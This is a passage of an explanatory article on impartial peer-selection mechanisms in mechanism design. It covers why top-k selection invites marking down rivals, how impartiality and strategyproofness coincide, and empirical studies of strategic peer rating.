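# Impartial mechanisms: choosing winners among agents who evaluate one another

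## What does it mean for competitors to have no reason to misreport?

An impartial mechanism is a rule for choosing winners from a group whose members judge one another, where no member's judgement of the others affects that member's own chance of winning. It is a topic in mechanism design, a field between economics and computer science that studies which rules produce good collective results when people have private information and pursue their own interests. Many groups pick winners from among their members. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) lists conference awards, course grades, telescope time, aid for poor households, loans to entrepreneurs, the best footballer of the year and the papacy. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) adds the votes by which ancient Athenians expelled a fellow citizen, and speculative proposals to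 let AI systems vote on which of them to destroy as misaligned.

A prize decided by colleagues' nominations can give people a reason to misreport. Suppose, in a variation on an example from Olckers and Walsh's survey, that three people work in an office, each is asked to nominate the colleagues who deserve a prize, and the person with the most nominations wins. Ann nominates Ben and Carla, and Ben nominates Carla. Carla thinks Ben deserves the prize. If Carla nominates Ben, the two tie with two nominations each, and a coin toss decides the winner. If Carla nominates Ann or nobody, Carla wins with two nominations to Ben's one. Honesty therefore halves Carla's chance of winning, and nobody else in the office can tell whether Carla was sincere in leaving Ben out.

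### Agents, reports and arrows

Ann, Ben and Carla are *agents*, participants who evaluate one another and can win. An agent's *report* is what it tells the organisers about the others, such as nominations, scores or a ranking. A *mechanism* is a rule, possibly using chance, that turns all the reports into an outcome, usually a set of k winners. *Top-k selection* adds up the scores or nominations each agent receives and picks the k agents with the highest totals. The office rule is top-k selection with k = 1.

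*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) represents the reports as a graph. Each agent is a dot, and an arrow from one dot to another means that the first agent nominates the second. No arrow runs from a dot to itself. An agent has as many nominations as arrows pointing to it. In one of the paper's examples, the agents are websites and the arrows are links. A search engine that shows ten results is then choosing ten winners partly by the links that the competing sites placed. In any such graph, an agent such as Carla can add or remove only outgoing arrows, all of which point at competitors.

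For any such graph G, a mechanism gives each agent i a probability pᵢ(G) of winning. A deterministic mechanism uses only the probabilities 0 and 1. The probabilities add up to k if the mechanism always selects exactly k agents (an *exact* mechanism), and can add up to less if it may leave prizes unawarded. Models differ in what agents may report. Alon and colleagues let each agent nominate as many others as it likes, including none. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) studies the *single-nomination setting*, in which each agent must nominate exactly one other.

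### What an agent wants, and what it merely thinks

Carla has a stake in one question, whether Carla wins, and an opinion on another, who should win otherwise. The theory depends on keeping these apart. Moulin (2010), in *Impartial decision making among peers*, a conference talk, called the separation a necessary condition for an impartial process and gave four kinds of decision in which it is plausible:

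| Decision | What the agent has a stake in | What the agent has only an opinion on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing a sum of money | Its own share | How the others split the remainder |
| Awarding a prize | Whether it wins | Who wins if it does not |
| Ranking a group of peers | Its own rank | The order of the others |
| A jury whose members have favourites | Whether one of its favourites wins | Which candidate wins among its favourites, or among the rest |

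If agents report only on what is in the right-hand column, and their reports cannot change anything in the middle column, they have no conflict of interest.

In the standard model for prizes, an agent receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and 0 if it does not, whoever else wins, so its expected payoff is its probability of winning. This is a severe simplification. Holzman and Moulin allow an agent only three attitudes: it wants the prize, wants to avoid it (the "prize" may be a chore), or does not care. Alon and colleagues present the 1-or-0 payoff as the limit of a more realistic case in which an agent cares a great deal about its own selection and very little about who else is selected. They also describe an intermediate model, in which an agent gets 1 for winning plus a small amount β for each of its honest nominees who wins. The standard model sets β to zero. Once β reaches 1, an agent values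 a nominee's success as much as its own, and it has no reason to lie under top-k selection if ties are broken in a fixed order.

Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, say the assumption looks restrictive but note that the results of Alon and colleagues still hold as long as agents care more about being selected themselves than about their nominees being selected. The assumption fails when agents want to promote friends or block enemies, which is the subject of *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025).

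### Two definitions that turn out to be one

Mechanism design already had a demanding notion of honesty before anyone applied it to peers. A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible*, or DSIC, if every agent has a strategy that is best for it whatever the others do; *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026), which concerns the allocation of goods, is a recent work that defines the term this way. By a standard result, the revelation principle, a designer loses nothing by asking agents for their private information outright and requiring that the truth be the best answer. "Strategyproof" means the same thing. For peer selection the condition reads as follows. Let G be the graph in which agent i reports honestly, and let G′ be any graph that differs from G only in the arrows leaving i. Then

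pᵢ(G) ≥ pᵢ(G′).

Since this must hold whatever arrows the other agents draw, agent i need not guess what they will do.

*Impartial* is a condition on the same pairs of graphs, with an equality in place of the inequality. If G and G′ differ only in the arrows leaving i, then

pᵢ(G) = pᵢ(G′).

Impartiality and DSIC are equivalent in this model, although impartiality looks much stronger. It forbids an agent's report from having any effect on its own chance of winning, while DSIC seems to allow a mechanism to reward honest agents with a better chance. Impartiality implies DSIC because an agent whose report never changes its chance of winning cannot gain by lying.

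For the other direction, fix everybody else's reports and let x and y be any two reports that agent i could make. Write p(x) and p(y) for i's chance of winning after each. If i's honest opinion is x, DSIC requires p(x) ≥ p(y), because otherwise i would do better to report y. If i's honest opinion is y, DSIC requires p(y) ≥ p(x). The organisers do not know which opinion i holds, so the mechanism has to satisfy both inequalities, which means p(x) = p(y). Since x and y were arbitrary, no report gives i a better chance than any other. In the office example, nominating Ann gives Carla a chance of 1 and nominating Ben gives her a chance of one half. Carla has no reason to lie if she admires Ann, but she does if she admires Ben. To remove that reason without creating one in the other case, the two chances must be equal.

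The argument depends on two facts about the model, the first being that every report x could be someone's honest opinion. When some reports could not be, the mechanism has more freedom. For example, an organiser can disqualify anyone who submits an illegible ballot without giving anyone a reason to lie, because an illegible ballot does not express anyone's honest opinion.

The other fact is that an agent's opinion is about other people and does not change what winning is worth to that agent. Carla wants the prize equally whether she admires Ann or Ben. In an auction, a bidder's private information is about itself and does change what winning is worth, so an honest auction need not be impartial. Take a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and let the best rival bid be 7. A bidder who values the object at 10 gains 3 by bidding 10 and nothing by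 bidding 4. A bidder who values it at 4 gains nothing by bidding 4 and would lose 3 by bidding 10. Both are better off honest, yet the bid decides who wins. Because winning is worth different amounts to the two bidders, the two inequalities involve different payoffs and do not combine into an equality.

Because the condition is an equality, it also covers outcomes that agents want to avoid. Cembrano and colleagues point out that an Athenian afraid of expulsion had reason to vote against whoever else seemed likely to attract many votes, instead of the man he thought most deserved to be expelled. A rule under which his vote could not change his own risk of expulsion would have removed that reason, just as it removes Carla's.

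### Every answer is a best answer

If an agent's own report never affects their chance of winning, then honest reporting is a dominant strategy, and so is every other report. Holzman and Moulin draw this conclusion and find it convenient, because it lets them set incentives aside and judge a rule purely by how well it combines disinterested opinions. Economists tend to dislike "bossy" rules, under which one person can change another's outcome without changing their own, but an impartial rule has to be bossy if it uses the reports at all.

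An impartial mechanism gives Carla no reason to lie, but also no reason to be truthful or even to think hard about Ben's merits. Olckers and Walsh stress that indifferent agents may therefore settle on many different patterns of reporting, some of which lead to poor winners whom nobody has an incentive to vote out. The usual reply, which Fischer and Klimm give, is that people who cannot affect their own chances will generally name the person they think deserves to win. This is reasonable for colleagues who take some interest in the result. The model with a small positive β supports it, since once an agent's own chance is fixed, even a faint wish to see a favourite win is a reason to name that favourite, provided the rule never lets a nomination hurt the nominee. That wish may not be enough, though, to make an agent spend effort forming an opinion.

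Impartiality is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Giving the prize to the longest-serving employee is impartial, and so is drawing a name from a hat. It is harder to be impartial and also choose winners whom the group supports.

### Why the classic impossibility theorem does not apply

Readers who know voting theory will suspect that a strategyproof way to choose among several candidates is either impossible or trivial. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that no significant voting system in which chance plays no role can rule out strategic voting. Mark Satterthwaite published a companion result in 1975. Bonifacio (2023) states the combined theorem in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*: when there are more than two alternatives and voters may have any preferences over them, a rule is unanimous and strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial,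 meaning that one voter always decides.

Peer selection differs from an ordinary election in the range of preferences a strategyproof rule must handle. In voting theory, the voters are not the candidates, and a voter may rank the candidates in any order. Five candidates allow 120 strict rankings, and a strategyproof rule must ensure that no voter with any of those rankings can gain by lying. In the standard model of peer selection, an agent who competes for a single prize against four peers, and wants it, has only one ranking, with itself first and the other four tied below. A voter who prefers her second choice to her third can gain by misreporting even when her favourite cannot win, but an agent who does not care which rival wins has no such incentive. Alon and colleagues observe that, because of this restriction, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance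 do not apply to peer selection.

In a sense the mechanism elicits the agents' opinions of one another, not their preferences, since everybody already knows that each agent wants the prize. In an ordinary election, the voters' opinions of the candidates are the same thing as their preferences.

### Honest on average, or honest for every draw

Many mechanisms in this literature use chance, and for those "no gain from lying" has two meanings. A mechanism is strategyproof *in expectation* if no agent can raise its probability of winning, averaged over the mechanism's random choices, by misreporting. It is *universally* strategyproof if no agent could gain by misreporting even after the random choices were fixed, which makes the mechanism a lottery over rules that are each strategyproof.

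A contrived office rule can be strategyproof in expectation without being universally strategyproof. The organiser tosses a coin in secret. On heads, Ann wins if she nominates Ben; on tails, she wins if she nominates Carla; otherwise, Ben wins. Ann's chance is one half whichever name she writes, so the rule is strategyproof in expectation. But if she glimpses the coin, she can win for certain by picking the right name, so the rule is not universally strategyproof. Tossing a coin between Ann and Ben and ignoring all the ballots gives the same odds and is safe even when everyone watches the toss. The stronger property therefore depends on how the organiser carries out the draw, not only on the odds.

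A more useful example of the stronger property is *random dictatorship*, which draws one agent at random and gives the prize to that agent's nominee. If Ben is drawn, he cannot win because he cannot nominate himself, and no other ballot counts, so nobody could have gained by submitting a different ballot. The same holds whoever is drawn.

When the only outcomes are winning and not winning, cautious and reckless agents both prefer a higher probability of winning. Honesty on average therefore doesn't depend on how agents weigh risks, unlike in many other parts of mechanism design, where this makes it suspect. It can still fail if somebody learns the random draw early or influences it.

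Alon and colleagues adopt the weaker definition, which requires only that a mechanism be strategyproof on average over its random draws. This strengthens their negative results, because any limit on such mechanisms also applies to those that are strategyproof for every draw. Their own mechanism splits the agents at random into groups and judges each group only by nominations from outside it. It meets the stronger definition because it would be strategyproof for any fixed split.

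### Where the idea came from

The word "impartial" in this sense dates from *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008), which deals with partners who must share a sum according to their views of one another's contributions. The paper distinguishes two ways of being partial. An agent is overtly partial when it makes claims about its own share, and a rule can prevent this by not asking for them. An agent is covertly partial when it distorts its report on the others to raise its own share indirectly, and a rule can prevent this only by making that share independent of the report.

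Two groups then applied the idea to choosing winners. *Sum of Us*, by Alon and colleagues, circulated in 2009 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2011. It uses the computer science term "strategyproof", but its formal definition is the equality given above. Alon and colleagues took top-k selection as the ideal and asked what fraction of the ideal winners' nominations a strategyproof mechanism can guarantee. Holzman and Moulin, whose work circulated in 2010 and was published in 2013, listed properties that a reasonable rule should have, such as never giving the prize to someone with no nominations, and asked which of them are compatible with impartiality. They also acknowledged earlier work by the economists Kato and Ohseto on the exchange of goods. In 2002 and 2004, Kato and Ohseto had built rules that give everything to one agent, whose own message doesn't affect whether it is chosen.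 The messages were abstract signals rather than opinions, and the aim was to refute a conjecture that efficient and strategyproof allocation among four or more people must always exclude someone.

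## Why does banning self-votes not make top-k selection honest?

Banning self-votes stops an agent from raising its own score directly, but the agent can still improve its chance of selection by giving its competitors low scores, because top-k selection compares agents' scores. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models score one another's answers and barred them from scoring their own. They concede that this does not make the ranking impartial, because a model's scores for its competitors can still affect its own rank.

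Let sᵢ be the total score that agent i receives from the others, and let tᵢ be the k-th highest total among the other agents. Agent i wins a place if sᵢ > tᵢ and loses if sᵢ < tᵢ, with some tie-break if they are equal. Under the ban, i contributes nothing to sᵢ, but i's report can still affect tᵢ because the other agents' totals may include scores from i. Lowering a rival's score can only lower tᵢ or leave it unchanged.

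### Four agents and two places

Suppose four agents score one another out of 10, the two with the highest totals win, and these are their honest opinions:

| | A receives | B receives | C receives | D receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From A | – | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| From B | 9 | – | 7 | 5 |
| From C | 8 | 8 | – | 3 |
| From D | 9 | 7 | 5 | – |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 20 | 12 |

A and B win with 26 and 22 points, while C has 20 and D has 12. To win outright, C must beat the second-highest total among its rivals, which is 22. If C gives B a 5 instead of an 8, B's total drops to 19, which lowers the threshold for C to 19 as well, and C takes second place with the same 20 points. (A 6 would have produced a tie.) The scores alone don't reveal that C was dishonest, since D honestly gave C a 5.

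C could do this because its total was close to the bar. The next table compares each agent's total with the bar it faces when it reports honestly, and with the lowest and highest bars it could produce by changing its report.

| Agent | Own total | Bar if it gives every rival 0 | Bar if it is honest | Bar if it gives every rival 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 26 | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 22 | 13 | 20 | 23 |
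| C | 20 | 14 | 22 | 24 |
| D | 12 | 15 | 22 | 25 |

A wins and D loses whatever they report. B and C are *pivotal agents*, meaning that each could change its own outcome by changing its report. B has nothing to gain from lying here, but only because it thinks C deserves a 7. If B thought C deserved a 10 and reported that, C would finish with 23 points and B would lose its place. Under top-k selection, winners as well as losers can therefore have a reason to underrate a rival.

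In larger groups, the pivotal agents are also near the cut-off. *Impartial Peer Review* (Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, 2015) shows that when each applicant reviews m of the other proposals, at most m losing applicants, all ranked in the top k + m, could get in by lowering the scores they give. An applicant can pull down only the m proposals it reviews, so it can climb at most m places. With 20 grants and seven reviews each, only the applicants in places 21 to 27 could profit. Likewise, only the winners in places 14 to 20 could lose their grants by scoring others more generously.

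Within that band, an agent closer to the bar needs a smaller lie, and a given lie is more likely to work. This fits the observation in *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) that figure skating judges marked down the close rivals of a skater from their own country only while that skater was still in contention.

Keeping the scores secret until the end does not remove the problem, because an agent can score strategically without knowing where it stands. Its report cannot change its own total, and lower scores for rivals can only help it, so giving every rival a 0 is at least as good for it as any other report, whatever the others do. If all four agents cared only about winning and reasoned this way, all four totals would be 0 and the tie-break would choose the winners.

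### Other ways of adding up the scores

Organisers can limit a single judge's influence in several familiar ways. Some make lying harder or less rewarding, but none makes top-k selection impartial.

If every agent receives the same number of reviews, ranking by average gives the same order as ranking by total. Adding reviewers reduces the influence of each report. With thirty reviewers and a ten-point scale, one report can move a rival's average by at most a third of a point. But the gaps between adjacent scores also tend to shrink as the field grows, so a third of a point may still decide the last winning place.

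Many judged sports use a *trimmed mean*, which discards the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Suppose a rival's honest marks are 9, 8, 7 and 6, for a trimmed mean of 7.5, and the judge who gave the 8 changes it to 0. The 0 is discarded, but the 6 now counts, and the rival's result falls to 6.5. The ordinary average would have fallen from 7.5 to 5.5, so trimming halves the damage here. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, describe the same effect for inflated marks, where a judge's extreme score raises the average even when it is discarded, because another judge's high score stays in.

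Trimming may also make judges more careful. Krumer and colleagues studied 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, a sport that began trimming in the 2018/19 season. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.365 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the rest of the panel did, and afterwards 0.125 points more. The drop is large but imprecisely estimated and not statistically significant. It may come from embarrassment, since the published results show which marks the organisers discarded. But in figure skating, Liu and Shen calculate that trimming a nine-judge panel removes only a small part of a bias of typical size. A slightly biased mark often falls within the range of the other marks, so it isn't trimmed.

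Repeatedly trimming the highest and lowest scores leaves the median, the middle score. The median has a reputation for honesty because of a theorem that Moulin proved in 1980. If each person has an ideal value for the outcome and likes other values less the further they are from it, then under the median rule each person does best by stating their ideal. But a competitor's ideal score for a rival is not the score the rival deserves. C's ideal value for B's score is 0, so by the theorem C does best by writing 0.

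The four agents' median scores are A 9, B 7, C 7 and D 4. C can no longer hurt B, because the other two judges both gave B a 7 and the median stays at 7 whatever C writes. But B and C are now tied for second place, and B can win it outright by giving C a 6 instead of a 7, which lowers C's median to 6. C had to lie by three points under top-k selection, while B has to lie by only one here. If the tie-break favours B, B has no need to lie, but it is still pivotal because it would lose the place if it honestly gave C an 8.

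*Rank points* limit exaggeration differently. Each judge ranks the others, with the most points for first place and none for last, so no judge can push a rival lower than last. The US National Science Foundation tried this in a pilot in which each grant applicant ranked seven competing proposals. Kurokawa and colleagues concluded that applicants could often still help their own proposals by ranking strong competitors lower, though they would lose part of a small bonus for agreeing with the other reviewers. Among the four agents, suppose first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points. C rates A and B equally, and ranks A first and B second. B and C then tie on 3 points. If C moves B to last place, behind D, B has 2 points and C wins the place alone.

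The remaining repair is to rescale each judge's scores so that harsh and generous judges count equally. Olckers and Walsh note that banning self-scores makes differences in severity a bigger problem. Suppose Ann would give herself 10 and Ben 9, while Ben would give Ann 6 and himself 5. Both think Ann is better, but without the self-scores Ben has a 9 and Ann a 6. Rescaling is a reasonable way to correct for severity, but it does not remove the motive to lie. In *Strategyproof Peer Selection*, Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) examined a rule that makes every judge's scores add up to the same amount and then takes the top k, and called it "highly manipulable". If each of the four agents has 100 points to distribute in proportion to its scores, the totals are roughly A 128, B 112, C 99 and D 61. C's original lie, a 5 for B, now leaves B just ahead on 101. If C gives B a 4 instead, B falls to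 97 and C wins.

Margalit and colleagues rescaled their language models' scores in a similar way, and no model moved more than two places in the ranking. Their models were not trying to win, so the exercise tests the effect of severity but not of manipulation.

Rank points and rescaling do stop judges from simply giving everyone a 0, because points taken from one rival must go to another. A judge's best lie is now to give the spare points to someone harmless, such as A, who will win anyway, or D, who cannot. Choosing well takes some knowledge of the standings, which may deter some agents but gives an advantage to those who are well informed and willing to calculate. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2019) gives this advantage as one reason to prefer strategyproof rules.

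### One nomination each

The problem remains even when agents have no scores to shade. In the single-nomination setting, each agent must name exactly one other agent, and the natural rule is plurality voting, where the agent with the most nominations wins. Holzman and Moulin show in a few lines that plurality voting is not impartial, however the organisers break ties.

Suppose there are at least three agents and each receives exactly one nomination. With four, A could name B, B name C, C name D, and D name A. Everyone ties, so say the tie-break chooses A. If A names C instead of B, C wins with two nominations, since no one else has more than one. So if A honestly prefers C, A does better by naming B. The same argument works for any tie-break, because whichever agent it favours would lose by naming someone else. It also works for a lottery, since at least one agent must have a positive chance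 of winning the tie, and that chance falls to zero if the agent switches.

Changing the formula does not help if the organisers count anonymous ballots. Holzman and Moulin prove that a rule that uses no chance and depends only on how many nominations each agent receives can be impartial only if the same agent always wins. Suppose one nomination moves from one of agent B's rivals to another. Since the ballots are anonymous, B might have cast that nomination, so impartiality requires that the move not change whether B wins. (In a few extreme cases B could not have cast it, and the proof handles these in two steps.) Repeating such moves shows that whether B wins can depend only on B's own number of nominations, and the same is true of every other agent.

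Let A be the winner when everyone has one nomination. It follows that A wins whenever it has exactly one nomination. If B could win with some other set of totals, there would be a set of ballots in which A has one nomination and B has its winning number. Both would then have to win, but there is only one prize. So no one but A can ever win.

A useful deterministic impartial rule must therefore take account of who cast which ballot, and the moving bar shows how. If the bar C has to clear left out C's own scores, C could write anything about B without helping itself. The second table shows the result of doing this for everyone, in the column where each agent gives its rivals 0. The bars there are 12 for A, 13 for B, 14 for C and 15 for D. No agent can influence its own bar, so the rule is impartial, but A, B and C all clear their bars and there are only two places. In the ring of four nominations,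 the same method gives each agent one nomination and a bar of one, and nobody clears it. The difficulty is to make every agent's bar independent of its own report and still award the right number of places.

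## Do evaluators actually mark down their rivals?

Few evaluators give every rival a 0, even though doing so could improve their own chances under top-k selection. But researchers have seen people give lower scores when a prize depended on the scores, mostly to the rivals who threatened them most.

Low scores alone don't prove that evaluators mark down their rivals. The rival may have done poor work, or the judge may be hard on everybody or have made a mistake. So the studies compare the scores a competitor gives with those given by someone who has nothing to gain, or with those the same person gives when nothing is at stake.

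### Checking the scores against a neutral judge

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) paid 160 students, in sessions of eight, to spend half an hour printing letters and putting them in hand-addressed envelopes. Each student then counted the other seven students' envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. A US Postal Service letter carrier later counted and rated all the envelopes as a neutral benchmark.

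Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate and competed for a $25 prize for the highest producer, and the supervisor alone judged who had produced the most. In a third version, the supervisor and the seven peers had an equal say in each student's pay and in who won the $25. The table gives averages per student.

| Pay | Envelopes made | Quality-adjusted, letter carrier | Quality-adjusted, peers |
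| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No prize | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Prize, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Prize, peers' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When there was no prize, peers were if anything a little generous to one another. When their reports counted towards the prize, they credited one another with two envelopes fewer than the letter carrier did, a shortfall of about a fifth. They also marked one another down by about one envelope when the supervisor alone decided the winner and a low mark could not help anybody win. That gap is only marginally significant (p = 0.09), but if it is real, nearly half of the marking down came from competitive feeling rather than strategy. An impartial mechanism removes the strategic reason to mark rivals down, but it may not remove the competitive feeling.

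The students lied more about quality than about numbers, because a low quality mark was easier to excuse. They systematically undercounted only those who had made more envelopes than they had, reporting a lead of four envelopes as about three. When the peers' reports affected the outcome, a student who had made exactly as many envelopes as the rater could expect a quality mark about 0.19 below the letter carrier's.

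The prospect of unfair marks also reduced output. Only 60 per cent of the students in the third version expected their peers to report their output correctly, and they made fewer envelopes than students who had no prize to compete for. Once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the loss of quality-adjusted output disappeared. Students who expected honest reports also undercounted others' output less, so distrust may encourage undercounting.

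The participants were students working for half an hour, and the benchmark was one letter carrier's judgment of envelope quality. The design also does not show how often the wrong student won. The version Carpenter and colleagues published in 2010, for which Olckers and Walsh list 224 participants, has the same central result, that the prize raised effort only when peers could not influence it.

Experienced workers behaved in much the same way. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, hired 630 vegetable packers in West Bengal to pack tomatoes in groups of three, three minutes at a time. The best packer in each group earned 200, 500 or 800 rupees more than the other two, in an area where a day's work paid roughly 400 to 600. In the main treatments the three payments always added up to 1,400 rupees. An outside expert judged the baskets in some sessions, and the packers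 judged one another in the rest, where the expert also rated every basket without their knowledge.

Undercounting and unfair quality marks both rose sharply as the prize gap grew, and the quality marks were distorted more than the counts. This cancelled the gains in output that larger gaps produced under the expert. When the packers could choose their pay scheme for a last round, nearly all those judged by the expert chose the larger gap, while most of those judged by peers chose the smaller one. Most peer-judged packers chose the smaller gap even in an extra treatment where the larger one came with more money for the group.

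The comparison between prize gaps is convincing because each packer worked under two of them. The comparison between peer and expert evaluation is weaker because the main peer sessions took place in December 2023, while the expert sessions took place in June and November 2024 with workers from other villages. In earlier laboratory work, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011, *Sabotage in Tournaments*) also saw more sabotage when the difference in pay was larger, and less when the experimenters called it "sabotage".

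### Which rivals suffer

Whether evaluators mark down their rivals depends partly on how prizes are awarded. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) had 144 students create artworks and grade those of three others. According to Olckers and Walsh, students gave their direct competitors lower marks than they gave other peers when the winners had to split a prize. They treated competitors and other peers alike when each winner received a fixed prize and there was no limit on the number of winners.

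Competition also made reviewers agree less and, judging by 23,627 ratings from outsiders, reject more good work. Some of the disagreement may be innocent, because competition also made the artworks more varied, and unusual art is probably harder to agree about. Variety less easily explains the harsher marks for direct competitors. A rule that only stopped reviewers from affecting their own chances of acceptance would leave them a motive to mark down competitors, because they would still gain from sharing the reward with fewer people.

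A 2018 experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues, which Olckers and Walsh also describe, used a quota to change who women's closest rivals were. Two men and two women worked on tasks as a group, and the two whom the group reported as most productive earned more. When the experimenters reserved at least one of the higher payments for a woman, women became more likely to under-report other women's work. Men under-reported women and men equally.

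The largest body of evidence comes from Threadless, which runs weekly T-shirt design contests. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analyses 38 million anonymous ratings made there over ten years, on a scale of 0 to 5 stars. The raters were all designers, but someone who entered a contest one week might only rate designs the next week. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's ratings when competing and when not, and compare the ratings that competitors and non-competitors gave the same design.

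On average, competing made designers rate each other slightly more generously. They gave rivals 0.02 more stars and were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give them no stars. But this average combines leniency towards weak designers with harsher ratings among strong ones. The strongest designers were up to six percentage points more likely to give another strong designer no stars when both were competing. This fits the argument that only agents near the cut-off have much to gain from lying.

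In 2005 Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning. Over the next six months, the chance that a competitor gave a rival no stars rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to bystanders. Riedl and colleagues take this as evidence that the prize drove the low ratings, and a test with a false date four weeks earlier showed no such rise. Before the change, though, competitors had been 3.7 points less likely than bystanders to give no stars, so on average they were still more lenient afterward. The method can detect a change in how often people give low ratings, but it can't identify any particular rating as dishonest.

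Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, found a similar mixture in the records of a Chinese professional services firm. Everyone in a department rated everyone else from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to rank in the top half of colleagues at the same level and also meet objective requirements such as tenure and academic qualifications. Colleagues at the same level were therefore competitors, and those who had met the objective requirements were the most serious rivals. The table shows ratings relative to those that colleagues at another level gave to employees who had not met the objective requirements.

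| Employee | From colleagues of another rank | From colleagues of the same rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has not met the requirements | 0 | +0.44 |
| Has met the requirements | +0.17 | +0.11 |

Colleagues of another rank rated employees higher if they met the requirements, while competitors rated them lower. Huang and colleagues call this "discriminatory generosity", and it consists mostly of generosity to weak rivals. Competitors rated weak rivals 0.44 points higher than other colleagues did, but rated strong ones only 0.06 points lower. In a ranking, praising weak rivals hurts a strong one almost as much as criticism would, and it is much harder to object to.

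Employees were not randomly assigned to meet the requirements, and colleagues of the same rank may see a different side of one another's work. The sample size of 432 that Olckers and Walsh give is the number of yearly records, which come from only 153 employees.

### Friends and honest mistakes

Moving a friend up a ranking moves somebody else down, so favouritism can look like an attack on a rival. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) had 1,345 owners of very small businesses in India rank one another, and used cash grants to test the rankings. The owners knew a lot about their peers. The average business earned an estimated 9.4 per cent a month on extra capital, while those the community placed in the top third earned 24 to 30 per cent.

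Owners' rankings became substantially less accurate when they could influence who received a grant, and Olckers and Walsh note that owners then favoured friends and family even more than usual. Hussam and colleagues tried two remedies, letting other participants hear each report and making small payments for reports that matched the community's view, and both helped. A replication by Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, found that the results hold under other ways of handling outliers and grouping the rankings.

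It is unclear from the loss of accuracy alone whether owners were trying to help themselves or their friends. Relatives and friends rose in the rankings, which suggests favouritism. An impartial mechanism does not prevent favouritism, because an agent can promote a cousin without affecting its own chances of winning.

Plain error, by contrast, should not depend on the stakes. About a fifth of the students' envelope counts were wrong even when there was no prize. When Dupas and colleagues asked residents of Abidjan to rank their neighbours from poorest to richest, many of the rankings were circular (A poorer than B, B poorer than C, C poorer than A), and they matched other measures of wealth only weakly. Errors like these make a ranking less accurate without biasing it against anyone in particular. But once there was a prize and the peers' reports counted, more than half of the envelope counts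 were wrong. Carelessness can't explain that increase or its tilt against the more productive students.

### How common it is, and when it changes the winner

People rarely tell the complete lie that is optimal in theory. Of the roughly 280 counts that students made when their reports affected the prize, nine gave a rival zero. People are also not very good at lying strategically. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment in which Stelmakh and colleagues encouraged 55 students to manipulate their rankings of one another. Many reversed their honest ranking, which did not help them and could raise the closest rivals of students near the bottom. With nudging and a few rounds of practice against honest computer players, most learned to put their closest rivals last and the most distant ones first.

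Small distortions can still change results when many people make them in the same direction. A Threadless design received about 250 ratings from designers, about 50 of them from that week's competitors. A competitor who gave it no stars instead of three would have lowered its average by about a hundredth of a star. Yet Riedl and colleagues estimate that without sabotage a different design would have come first in 12 per cent of the 511 contests, and in 25 per cent of the close ones. At least one of the top three places would have changed in 48 per cent of all contests.

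Threadless also let designers rate their own entries, and 97 per cent of those ratings were five stars. Removing them would have changed the winner in only 1.4 per cent of contests, probably because most designers rated themselves highly and the effects largely cancelled out. Banning self-votes would thus have stopped the more blatant abuse but left the more harmful one, marking down rivals. The figures for changed winners come from simulations that hold everything else constant, and they concern the top-rated design. Threadless staff chose several designs a week to print from among the highest rated, so a change at the top did not always change who was paid.

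In the Chinese firm, competitors had less influence. Huang and colleagues simulated promotions without the ratings from colleagues of the same rank, and the average chance of promotion moved by 0.03 percentage points. The average can hide larger changes for individuals, because one employee's gain in a ranking is usually another's loss. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, against an average chance of 56 per cent, and nearly half of the records did not change. The distortion stayed small because most ratings came from people who were not competing for the same promotion. Among the tomato packers, each rival supplied half of a competitor's score, so one dishonest report could decide who won.

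None of these studies observed journal or grant reviewers, so the percentages do not carry over directly to science. But a conference could make the Threadless comparison if some but not all of its reviewers had submitted papers that year.

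## How far can a rule get without using chance?

Two agents are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose Ann and Ben nominate each other for a single prize, and a fixed rule with no lottery must pick one of them. If it picks Ann and Ben then withdraws his nomination, only his own report has changed, so under an impartial rule he still loses and Ann still wins, even though she now has no nominations and he has one. The same problem arises with the roles reversed if the rule picks Ben.

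A mechanism is *α-optimal* if its winners' expected total nominations are always at least α times the highest total that any k agents hold. Ann wins without receiving the only nomination cast, so a deterministic impartial rule that always awards the prize cannot guarantee any fraction above zero. With a lottery, the best possible guarantee for one prize is one half.

### Odd and even numbers

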